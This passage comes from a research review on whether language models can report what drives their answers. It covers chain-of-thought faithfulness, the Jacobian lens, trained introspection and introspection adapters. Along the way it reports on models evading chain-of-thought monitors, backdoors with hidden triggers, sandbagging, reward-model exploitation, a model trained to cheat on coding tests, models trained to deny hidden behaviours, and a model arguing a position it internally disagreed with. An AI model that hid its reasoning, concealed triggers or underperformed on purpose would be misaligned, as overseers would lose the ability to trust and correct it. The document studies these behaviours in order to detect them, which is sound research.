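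On present evidence, a flat curve shows that more sampling will not bring out the premise, but it leaves open whether anything else would. To show that it has access to what influenced its answer, a model would have to pass Nisbett and Wilson's test by reporting influences more accurately than an outsider could guess them. It would also have to say correctly when the same feature had made no difference. Counting mentions tests neither ability, because a model that learned to write "the black squares may have affected my answer" under every question would never miss a mention, despite having no access to what influenced its answer.

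### When the answer depends on the text

Most of these experiments used questions that a model could answer without writing anything first. Korbak and colleagues argue that long tasks force a model to write down some of its reasoning, which suggests that the text should reveal more on harder problems. Two studies from 2026 support the premise that hard tasks make a model depend on the text it writes.

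Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. On school arithmetic, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. The model nearly always reached the right answer without mentioning the error. It went wrong more often on general knowledge questions (22.3%) and on a set of hard reasoning problems (40.9%). Because they had changed numbers in the school arithmetic but claims in the other sets, they also tried changing numbers in harder arithmetic, and the model went wrong 64.5% of the time.

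Difficulty in this sense depends on the model, so a newer model may well not need its chain of thought on problems where Gemma did. Weighing a few facts in a loan file is probably easy for any current agent.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced a model's activations at the words of its chain of thought with activations from a run without one. As a control, they made a similar replacement elsewhere. In several models, replacing the chain-of-thought activations damaged the answer hardly more than the control did, though the gap tended to be larger for multi-step arithmetic than for simple cases. They warn that a small gap doesn't prove the model ignored its chain of thought, because the network may already have copied what it needed to other positions in an earlier layer.

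*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chain of thought can leave out important factors even when the model needs it to reach its answer. The prediction tasks were so hard that, without a chain of thought, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer in question. The text therefore could not be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

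To find how often a factor must have mattered, they compare the rate of correct answers with the factor present, p₁, and with it absent, p₀:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of runs when the file gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. If the model would have been correct without that information in at most 40% of runs, then at least 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses depended on it, so R is 20%. If the explanations for the correct diagnoses cite the patient's sex less than 20% of the time, they must omit it in some cases where it mattered. The true share may be higher than 20%, because sex may also have influenced diagnoses that the model could have reached without it.

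In Bürger and colleagues' medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the chain of thought was necessary, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need its chain of thought for one part of a task and not for another. For instance, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then take the patient's age into account in a single step while it composes the answer. They expect the chain of thought to become reliable about a factor only when the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on that factor. This is still a hypothesis, and they tested fairly small open-weight models.

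A long memo from the loan agent should therefore not reassure the officer much. The agent may need to write out its reasoning to add up A's debts and work out the ratio, but it needs no arithmetic to respond to the word "seasonal", so the memo could leave that influence out.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. However, this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

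### What changing the input cannot find

All of these tests find factors that influence the answer, and they can also show the direction and rough size of each factor's effect. But several different standing premises will usually fit the same result.

The paired test will also miss some factors. Suppose seasonal work counts against applicants with gaps between their addresses and in favour of those without. If the sentence causes 40 people to lose approval and 40 others to gain it, the paired test gives a value of zero. Arcuschin and colleagues would report no bias, even though the sentence decided 80 cases. The officer could find the pattern by testing the two groups separately, but only if she already suspected that addresses mattered. If a premise depended on a combination of pay dates, address gaps and phrasing, she would have little chance of choosing the right groups.

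The test has a more serious problem with a premise that affects every case. Suppose the agent assumes that interest rates will stay where they are. This affects every decision, since it determines how much debt an applicant can carry, but no file mentions interest rates. The officer can delete any sentence from A's file and the assumption will still affect the decisions on both versions, so any difference she finds between them will be due to something else. Arcuschin and colleagues' program would be unlikely to suggest testing for this assumption, because it bases its suggestions on the files' contents.

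She could create a contrast by contradicting the assumption. If she adds a note that rates will double next year and the agent starts to reject people it had approved, its earlier approvals probably relied on a more optimistic assumption about rates. Collins and Thorne did much the same with a post-apocalyptic version of the Monty Hall problem, which exposed the models' assumption that the contestant wanted the car. The evidence is still indirect, because an agent might respond to a note about rates without having assumed anything about them before.

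This method also requires someone to think of the assumption first, and people are least likely to question what they take for granted. Comparing the agent with another might help if the two disagreed, but models trained on much the same text may share their assumptions, as all 20 of Collins and Thorne's models seem to.

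## Which internal states a model can put into words

When a model repeatedly follows the black squares but never mentions them, its text cannot show whether it is leaving them out or has nothing to report. Its activations might show which is true if they reveal whether information about the squares' influence is in a form the model can talk about.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for reportable activations in several of Anthropic's production models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not first train the models to describe their own states. They found a small set of activations that the models could report and also used in reasoning, and much more processing that did not involve these activations.

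### The Jacobian lens

For each input token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the network multiplies this list by a fixed table, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. In earlier layers the list holds intermediate results in a different format, so applying W_U to it directly gives a less accurate reading.

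The Jacobian lens translates between the two formats. Suppose we take the list h at layer ℓ, change one of its numbers very slightly, and measure how much each number in the final list changes, both at the same place in the text and at later places. The table of all these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

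Here t is the position of the small change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table, rescale the result and apply W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

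The averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in one prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes the model more likely to write "8". Few other prompts mentioning spiders ask about legs, so over many prompts, strengthening the representation should more consistently affect how likely the model is to write "spider".

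The lens gives each token its own direction in the space of activations. There are more of these directions than the space has dimensions, so combining enough of them could imitate almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the *J-space*. The J-space part of any activation is the combination of this kind that is closest to it.

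At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 directions are active. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. They represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many relate to the same topic. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far showed up at any given point, and only one or two in any single layer.

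### Tests of report and of silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model named rugby instead.

The researchers had built the lens to find directions that affect what the model writes, which makes this result less surprising. As a harder test, they checked whether a concept could reach the model's report by another route. They derived a direction for each concept without the lens, by recording the model's activations when someone asked about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the direction's variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same strength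 and tried the swap with each.

They ran a similar test on silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out that the animal is a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The table shows how often swaps succeeded in each kind of test. The two columns use different measures of success, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

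| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five reports | New answer came first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, while holding the J-space fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space, but this part (the bottom row) had almost no effect on reports or on two-step answers unless it first changed something inside the J-space. The researchers looked for states that a model could talk about and found that the model also uses them to get from one step of an inference to the next, which the construction of the lens did not guarantee.

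Such a small share of the activations can matter this much because other parts of the network use it unusually heavily. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that far more components read from and write to these directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

### Processing that never takes a reportable form

In other experiments, researchers changed the J-space in the same way and found tasks that the change did not affect. In one set, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another, the model read text with lines of regular length, and they replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with one in the sixties.

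| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | Usual place | Usual place |

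The samples were small, with eight passages for language and eleven for line length, but the pattern was consistent. Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, and breaking a line in the right place requires something like a character count. The model evidently has this information in a form it uses but does not draw on in its reports.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four language tasks, although only two of them used it. The line length, by contrast, hardly appeared while the model was just continuing the text, but did appear when a question required it. So a model may be able to put something into words when asked, even though it was not in a reportable form when the model used it.

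The first row of the table shows how this can go wrong. After the swap, the model calls the passage French but would still continue it in Spanish. It has no motive to mislead anyone; its report and its writing come from different representations, and the researchers altered only the one behind the report. Without the swap, the two would usually agree, but nothing guarantees that they will.

In the loan case, the fact that A's work is seasonal might be in the J-space, where the agent could mention it, while the rejection depends on another copy of that information outside the J-space. The agent would then be like the model that continued the passage without using the "Spanish" in its J-space.

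The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a text. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on school arithmetic held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the intermediate results were in the written text instead of the J-space.

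A lending decision may not need reportable states. Judging whether an application looks good or bad is somewhat like judging whether a review is favourable, which the model could do without them. But weighing the applicant's income against a forecast is closer to answering a two-step question. An agent might do both for the same application.

The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how much activations differ from one another, not how much they affect a decision. It therefore doesn't show that nine-tenths of a model's reasons are unreportable. Most of the features that Gurnee and colleagues examined outside the J-space concerned grammar and other low-level processing, which an overseer would not want in an explanation. But low-level features can still cause harm. If an agent rejects everyone whose file contains the word "seasonal", its premise concerns the kind of surface detail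 that need not enter the J-space.

### What a word in the lens can prove

The lens shows some things that models leave out of their answers. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor supplied fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described invented research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it, something it could probably have put into words.

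In another test, the researchers found out which of two debatable outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, Sonnet 4.5 preferred. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the outcome it did not prefer. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that outcome in 88% of cases and almost never objected. It had some sign of disagreement in a form it could report, but did not report it. When the researchers began its answer with a factual error instead, the model nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

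In these cases the model did not state a thought, though the lens cannot show whether it omitted the thought or withheld it. It is harder to establish that a model could not state a thought, because a concept may be missing from the lens for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to express it. Gurnee and colleagues give several such reasons. The basic lens has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and an idea with no short name may not appear at all, even though the model can write a phrase of several tokens. Some readings made no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers the lens shows little, either because those layers contain nothing the model could report or because the lens fails that far from the output.

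The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related, as Gurnee and colleagues note about a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight". This matters for premises because a premise is a claim about how concepts relate. If the lens showed "seasonal", "winter" and "risk" while the loan agent read A's file, the agent might be assuming that income stops in winter, that winter workers have accidents, or nothing definite. A developer could investigate those words but would still have to find out what the agent did with them.

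Researchers have begun to work on the vocabulary problem. Gurnee and colleagues offer methods for deriving directions for phrases, which they expect others to improve. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on a model with a different vocabulary, the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, and they used the lens to find four such tokens, including "what does it mean" and "this sentence", when the model read puns, lines of verse and crossword clues.

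They then pushed the activations away from those tokens. Given the line "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the pun, but the altered one praised eggs as a breakfast. In a larger comparison, the same change made the model worse at recognising ambiguous text. Nanda calls the results preliminary, because pushing on activations can simply damage a model. He suspects English-language models have similar states that the lens can't name. If so, some states that now seem to have no description only lack a token, which is another reason to be cautious about calling a premise inexpressible.

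### What the critics accept

The word "workspace" in the title comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run unconsciously, and we become conscious of information when it enters a limited shared system that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in report and reasoning, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

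In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, welcome the findings but see several differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, which they call ignition. They did not think the paper had fully demonstrated ignition in the model. Gurnee's team then added an experiment that blended two country names in the model's input. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that brain activity circulates and can sustain itself, whereas a transformer passes information forward once for each token.

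The more important question for an overseer is whether a model's reportable representations all belong to one system. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, accept that the models have a privileged set of reportable representations but are less sure that these form a single connected stream. Some might be reportable because they are useful in arithmetic and others because they are useful in creative writing, each through its own mechanism. They add that a method that looks for directions with a strong influence on future words may well find directions that also have strong effects elsewhere, even if these directions have little else in common. If their worry is right, a developer who knows that a model can report its intermediate sums still knows little about whether it can report its views on seasonal work.

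Nanda was convinced that some such working memory exists, and he reproduced the main findings on Qwen, with weaker effects. His team could not replicate two experiments, one on planning rhymes and one on arithmetic, though he thinks the team's errors or Qwen's lesser ability could explain this. When he tested two-step questions on Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. "France" and "Paris" may have such similar representations that changing one partly changes the other, in which case the experiment would not isolate a step of reasoning.

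Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude. If the spider direction worked only because it contained a little of "8", swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect in the same layers. But the animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. That is good evidence for the larger model, but it does not show that every model keeps its intermediate steps in this form. Nanda expects the lens to miss some important states and raise many false alarms. He would use it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, then want to confirm them with other methods.

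### Reporting a sum without the method

Like a written chain of thought, the J-space seems to contain the results of steps but not the procedures that produced them. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 at the top first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. The model could presumably report any of these numbers.

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 by describing how to carry the 1, but when Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a different method inside that single step. One group of features produced a rough total in the low nineties. Another group dealt only with the last digits, so that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near the rough total that ends in 5.

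Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, and the sum is right, so someone who checked only the model's explanation would find nothing wrong. But the explanation gives a premise that would justify the answer instead of the one the model used. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people who invent explanations for their own choices. They suspect that the J-space has the same limitation, though they say nobody has yet documented it well enough.

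Nanda distinguishes tools that find the variables in a model's computation from tools that find its algorithm. The lens mainly finds variables. A factor such as "seasonal" can be a variable, and the word may appear in the activations while the agent reads A's file. The standing premise that makes "seasonal" count against A is part of the algorithm. It affects what the agent does with the word but need not appear as a word itself, just as the rule about last digits does not appear among 21, 42 and 49.

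### Dispositions that models can describe

In two earlier studies, models could report some of their own lasting dispositions, not only the contents of their activations. Researchers fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a narrow set of examples, but did not train them to describe what they had learned.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city identified only by a code. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in its prompt or written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained only on input-output pairs could write down the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated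 patterns.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned one model on examples of always choosing the riskier economic option, and another on code with security flaws. The training examples did not describe either habit, but the first model then described itself as inclined to take risks, and the second described its code as insecure.

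An outsider who saw only the question could not have guessed these answers, so they come closer to meeting Nisbett and Wilson's standard than an account of carrying the 1 does. But another possible explanation is that training a model to choose risky options strengthens a general idea of boldness, which then affects both its choices and how it describes itself. Its description would be true, and training would have caused it, but the model would not have examined how it made any particular choice. It might still invent a reason if asked why it picked one lottery over another.

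Another result from Betley and colleagues is closer to the loan case. They gave some models a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had such a habit, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not say what the trigger was. A loan agent with the same limitation might report that it is strict with some applicants but be unable to say that they are seasonal workers. The officer would know that the agent had a standing premise, but not which factor it applied to.

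The lens offers some evidence about how a model might become able to report a learned disposition. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. When it began to reply to ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "secretly", while a normal model's did not. But much of this signal was already present when the model had only read documents describing such cheating and had not yet practiced it. Reading about a habit may put the words for it into the J-space more readily than acquiring the habit from examples. The loan agent could easily have learned its view of seasonal work from examples alone.

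### Introspection and its errors

None of these studies shows that a model can notice its current internal state. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they strengthened the lightning direction while the model read the question, it reported a thought about lightning but did not start writing about lightning elsewhere in its reply. It named the planted concept in most trials. Disabling a small group of components that carry J-space contents from one token to another cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random components caused no comparable drop.

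So the model's reports can depend on its internal states in the right way. In the same experiment, though, the model also reported a state that it really had but was wrong about where the state came from. The researchers planted nothing and started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. The word the model was most likely to add was "elephant", and the lens showed that "elephant" had already been active while the model was reading the question. Perhaps the question brought elephants to mind, as telling people not to think of an elephant does.

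The loan officer would want the agent to get the second part right. An agent might correctly report that it had winter in mind when it read A's file, but then wrongly give winter as the reason for a rejection. The concept planted in these tests is also single, strong and has a name. An influence built up through millions of small changes in training may be much fainter and may have no single direction to report.

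### What decides between "did not" and "could not"

Nobody can yet predict whether a model can report a given piece of its processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that information enters the J-space when the model has to pass it to an operation specific to the task, and stays out when the task is so well practised that dedicated parts of the network can handle it. They chose tasks where this distinction was clear, and say that it is unclear for many practical tasks. They also have not found the mechanism that puts information into the J-space.

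The question a model expects to answer affects what the lens shows. In one experiment, the model read a short passage that led up to an adjective. When the researchers had first asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When they had first asked for the next word's part of speech, the lens showed "adjective" while the model was reading the same passage. This suggests that the officer might learn more by telling the agent, before it reads A's file, that it will have to explain how the type of work affected its decision. However, the instruction could also change the decision by drawing the agent's attention to the type of work.

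A model can probably describe a lasting disposition more easily when a short, familiar description exists. People often say "I take risks" about themselves, and Paris is a famous city, but there is no common phrase for a habit of giving slightly more weight to debt when pay dates are irregular. The evidence comes from a few narrow kinds of training, however, and the backdoor results show that a model can describe a habit without being able to name what triggers it.

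A developer with access to the loan agent's activations could test one premise directly by replacing "seasonal" with "permanent" in the J-space while the agent reads A's file, then checking both its description of A's work and its recommendation. If both changed, seasonal work would be influencing the recommendation through a representation the agent can report from, and it would make sense to press the agent for an explanation. If the agent described the work as permanent but still rejected A because of the sentence in the file, its decision would depend on information that its description of A does not draw on. The officer might then never learn the reason by questioning the agent.

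## Training a model to report its own premises

If questioning the loan agent fails, its developer could train it to give better answers. But training requires correct answers to learn from, and nobody at the bank knows which premise led the agent to reject A. Scoring the agent's explanations by how convincing the officer finds them would teach it to cite the debt ratio more fluently, because she finds that reason convincing.

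Researchers have trained models to report facts about themselves that the researchers can establish without asking the model. They may know the right answer because they implanted a preference, measured the model's activations or behaviour, or altered its weights in a known way. They then test whether the model reports correctly on something that was not in the training examples.

### Preferences that researchers implanted

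Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each pair differed on the same five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character picks the option with the higher score:

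score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale, and each ω is that attribute's weight. Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, giving natural light a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of −30. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet scores 72 − 24 = 48. Another with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 3 = 29, so he chooses the first.

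Plunkett and colleagues showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights behind them. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider similar choices and state only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not look back at their earlier choices, and they could not infer the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

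The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted weights, reported by the model that learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
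| The model's own weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row shows that the models could report much of what they had learned even without being trained to report it. For the third row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The last two rows cover 100 new characters with no implanted preferences, so the models relied on their own ideas of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports helped here too. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best correlation found for people reporting such weights is about 0.80.

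Unlike a count of mentions, this test penalises a model that claims every attribute mattered a great deal. The reports can still be substantially wrong, because a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the weights. The researchers also named the attributes in advance and discarded any report that left one out or invented one. The loan officer would therefore have to know that seasonal work might matter before she could ask for its weight.

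The result for the models' own preferences is the most relevant to the loan agent, but it is also the easiest to explain without introspection, because a person or another model might also guess Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. The training examples used random weights, so they can't have improved the models' common sense, but they may have taught the models to use the scale more consistently.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. As with the model that described itself as inclined to take risks, fine-tuning may simply have taught them a description, here of Macbeth's tastes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agrees that it does not rule out this explanation. An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily such a description could arise. Researchers fine-tuned a small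 model to begin its answers with arbitrary words, and it could then predict its own first word, although no training example included such a prediction.

A weight of −40 for seasonal work would give the officer only the size and direction of the factor's effect, not the standing premise behind it. A stored description like this can still be true, and she might be content with it.

### Answers measured inside the model

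Nobody implanted the loan agent's view of seasonal work, so a developer who wanted correct answers about it would have to measure something. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their answers from existing interpretability methods and trained models to give three kinds of explanation:

- **What a direction in the activations stands for.** If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct answer might be "city names".
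- **What an internal change would do.** The researchers replace activations at one point with activations from another input, and the model has to predict whether its answer changes and to what.
- **What part of the input mattered.** The model has to predict what its answer would be without certain words, such as a hint.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model has *privileged access* to itself, meaning that it can learn to explain its own workings more accurately than another model can. This repeats Nisbett and Wilson's test, except that the outsiders are also trained and see the same internal data. The researchers trained several models to describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each direction into the explaining model as if it were a word.

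The first score in the table is a judge's rating of how closely a description matched the accepted one. The second measures how well a description of a whole activation, which the models were not trained on, predicts where in a text the activation pattern will appear. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model giving the explanation | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
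| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| The same, after aligning its activations with the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No trained explainer: copy the label of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

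The larger model did worse, so general ability does not explain the advantage. But closely related models did about as well as the model itself. The advantage seems to come from having activations in a similar format, which would also explain why the larger model improved so much after alignment. If so, "privileged access" is a slightly misleading name, because a near-copy has the same access.

This could be convenient for a bank, because the developer could train a near-copy of the loan agent to explain its decisions without changing the agent itself. Li and colleagues kept the model they were explaining fixed and trained only the explainer, and they acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. They report an advantage for self-explanation on the other two kinds of question as well.

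The training labels can introduce false answers. They are descriptions produced by an automated procedure, and the trained model's own descriptions predicted activations slightly better (scoring 45.1 against 43.3), so some of the labels must have been poor. The method also doesn't identify which of the many thousands of directions determined the outcome of A's case. The developer has to choose a direction, and if the explanation is "temporary employment", she has a factor but still lacks the standing premise.

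A model trained to report its internal states can also answer correctly without using them, for instance when the surrounding text reveals the answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that altering internal states during training makes a model's answers depend on them more. The benefit carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. A developer therefore could not assume that a model trained to report on some of its layers would be accurate about the rest.

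### Reports that follow a changing model

A model that has only memorised a description of itself should keep giving that description after its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that some trained models do not. They asked Qwen3-8B questions such as how its answer to an exam question would change without a hint. They determined the correct replies before training by running the model with and without the hint, and never updated those replies.

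Training a model on explanations also changes how it behaves, so the explanations gradually go out of date. Suppose the loan agent originally rejects a file that mentions seasonal work but approves the same file without that sentence. It is then trained to say that removing the sentence would change its decision. If the training happens to make the agent approve both versions, this answer becomes wrong, but the agent receives no correction. We expect it to keep describing its earlier behavior, because that is what it is being trained to do.

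The trained model's explanation fit its current behaviour better than its old behaviour 79% of the time on new questions where the two differed. The figure was 82% for a task about moral judgements, in which the user's story was told in the first or third person, and 63% for a task about refusing requests from users in different roles. Guo and colleagues call this tendency *introspective coupling*.

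Their explanation is that the model learns to describe its answer by reusing the computation that produces the answer, so a change in that computation also changes the description. They tested this by transferring activations between pairs of questions with the same hint. Transfers that moved the model's answer also tended to move its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

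The effect depends on keeping the model's behaviour fairly stable during training. The training minimised a sum of two terms:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

With λ at zero, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current one. The correlation in the transfer test was also lower, at 0.53. A λ of 0.005 was enough to restore the effect on the exam questions.

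Guo and colleagues suspected that reusing the computation helps the model only if the training replies agree with its current behaviour often enough. To test this, they regenerated the replies throughout training and deliberately made some of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the replies were right. At 60%, the explanations no longer matched either the old or the current behaviour.

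Other results complicate this account. When Guo's team trained Qwen on explanations of another model's behaviour, Llama's, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. But accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps random errors do more damage than another model's consistent ones. Guo's team also reports that varying the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, produced evidence against their hypothesis. Agreement is therefore probably not the only condition.

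The model could also explain behaviour it had learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to those nonsense questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones, whereas a model without the nonsense training could explain them only at chance level. If a bank's supplier regularly updates the agent, the training on explanations might not have to be repeated each time.

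However, each model in these experiments learned to explain only one kind of cue, and the question always named the cue. The officer could get the same information by deleting the sentence and running the file again. The model may also reach an accurate reply by silently working out its answers with and without the cue and comparing them, which would not reveal why they differ.

### An adapter for many altered models

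A developer could make copies of the agent that differ in whether they assume interest rates will stay where they are, an assumption that deleting sentences from A's file will not expose. She could then compare the copies, and she would know the correct answer for each because she had altered it herself.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used altered copies in this way, though for behaviours rather than economic assumptions. They made hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit. One introduced new errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always recommended the cheapest home. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the variants, so that each variant would describe its own habit when asked open questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics.

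The researchers applied the same adapter to every variant, so to succeed it had to help each model produce a description that depended on that model's weights, rather than memorise one description. In a second stage, they sampled the adapter's reports on variants it had not yet seen and trained it to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

These questions do not mention an input or a suspected factor, so the method can reveal standing premises that tests on inputs miss. For example, an agent might answer that it always assumes stable interest rates. Shenoy's team did not test an assumption like that, and their closest examples were fixed decision rules, such as the one about the cheapest home.

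The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. One benchmark consists of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter and 53% of the time using the next best tool. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned nine models to obey harmful requests written in code. The adapter's reports led to the correct diagnosis at least once for seven of the nine, but the reports described the willingness to obey and never mentioned the code.

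A similar gap appeared with a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model reported 16 of its 52 related habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never stated the aim those habits had in common. The loan agent might likewise report that it marks down fruit pickers, ski instructors and Christmas shop staff without reporting the premise that their income stops for part of the year. The officer could try to infer that premise from the list, but she would again be guessing which premise the agent used.

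Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often attributes habits from its training examples to models that do not have them, especially to the original model. It mentioned something like deliberately answering badly in 33.0% of its reports on two models that did this to hide their abilities, but also in 15.8% of its reports on comparable models that did not. If one model in ten had the habit and these rates held, a single report of it would be true only about 19% of the time. The details were usually wrong too, because the adapter described passwords and question topics like those in its training.

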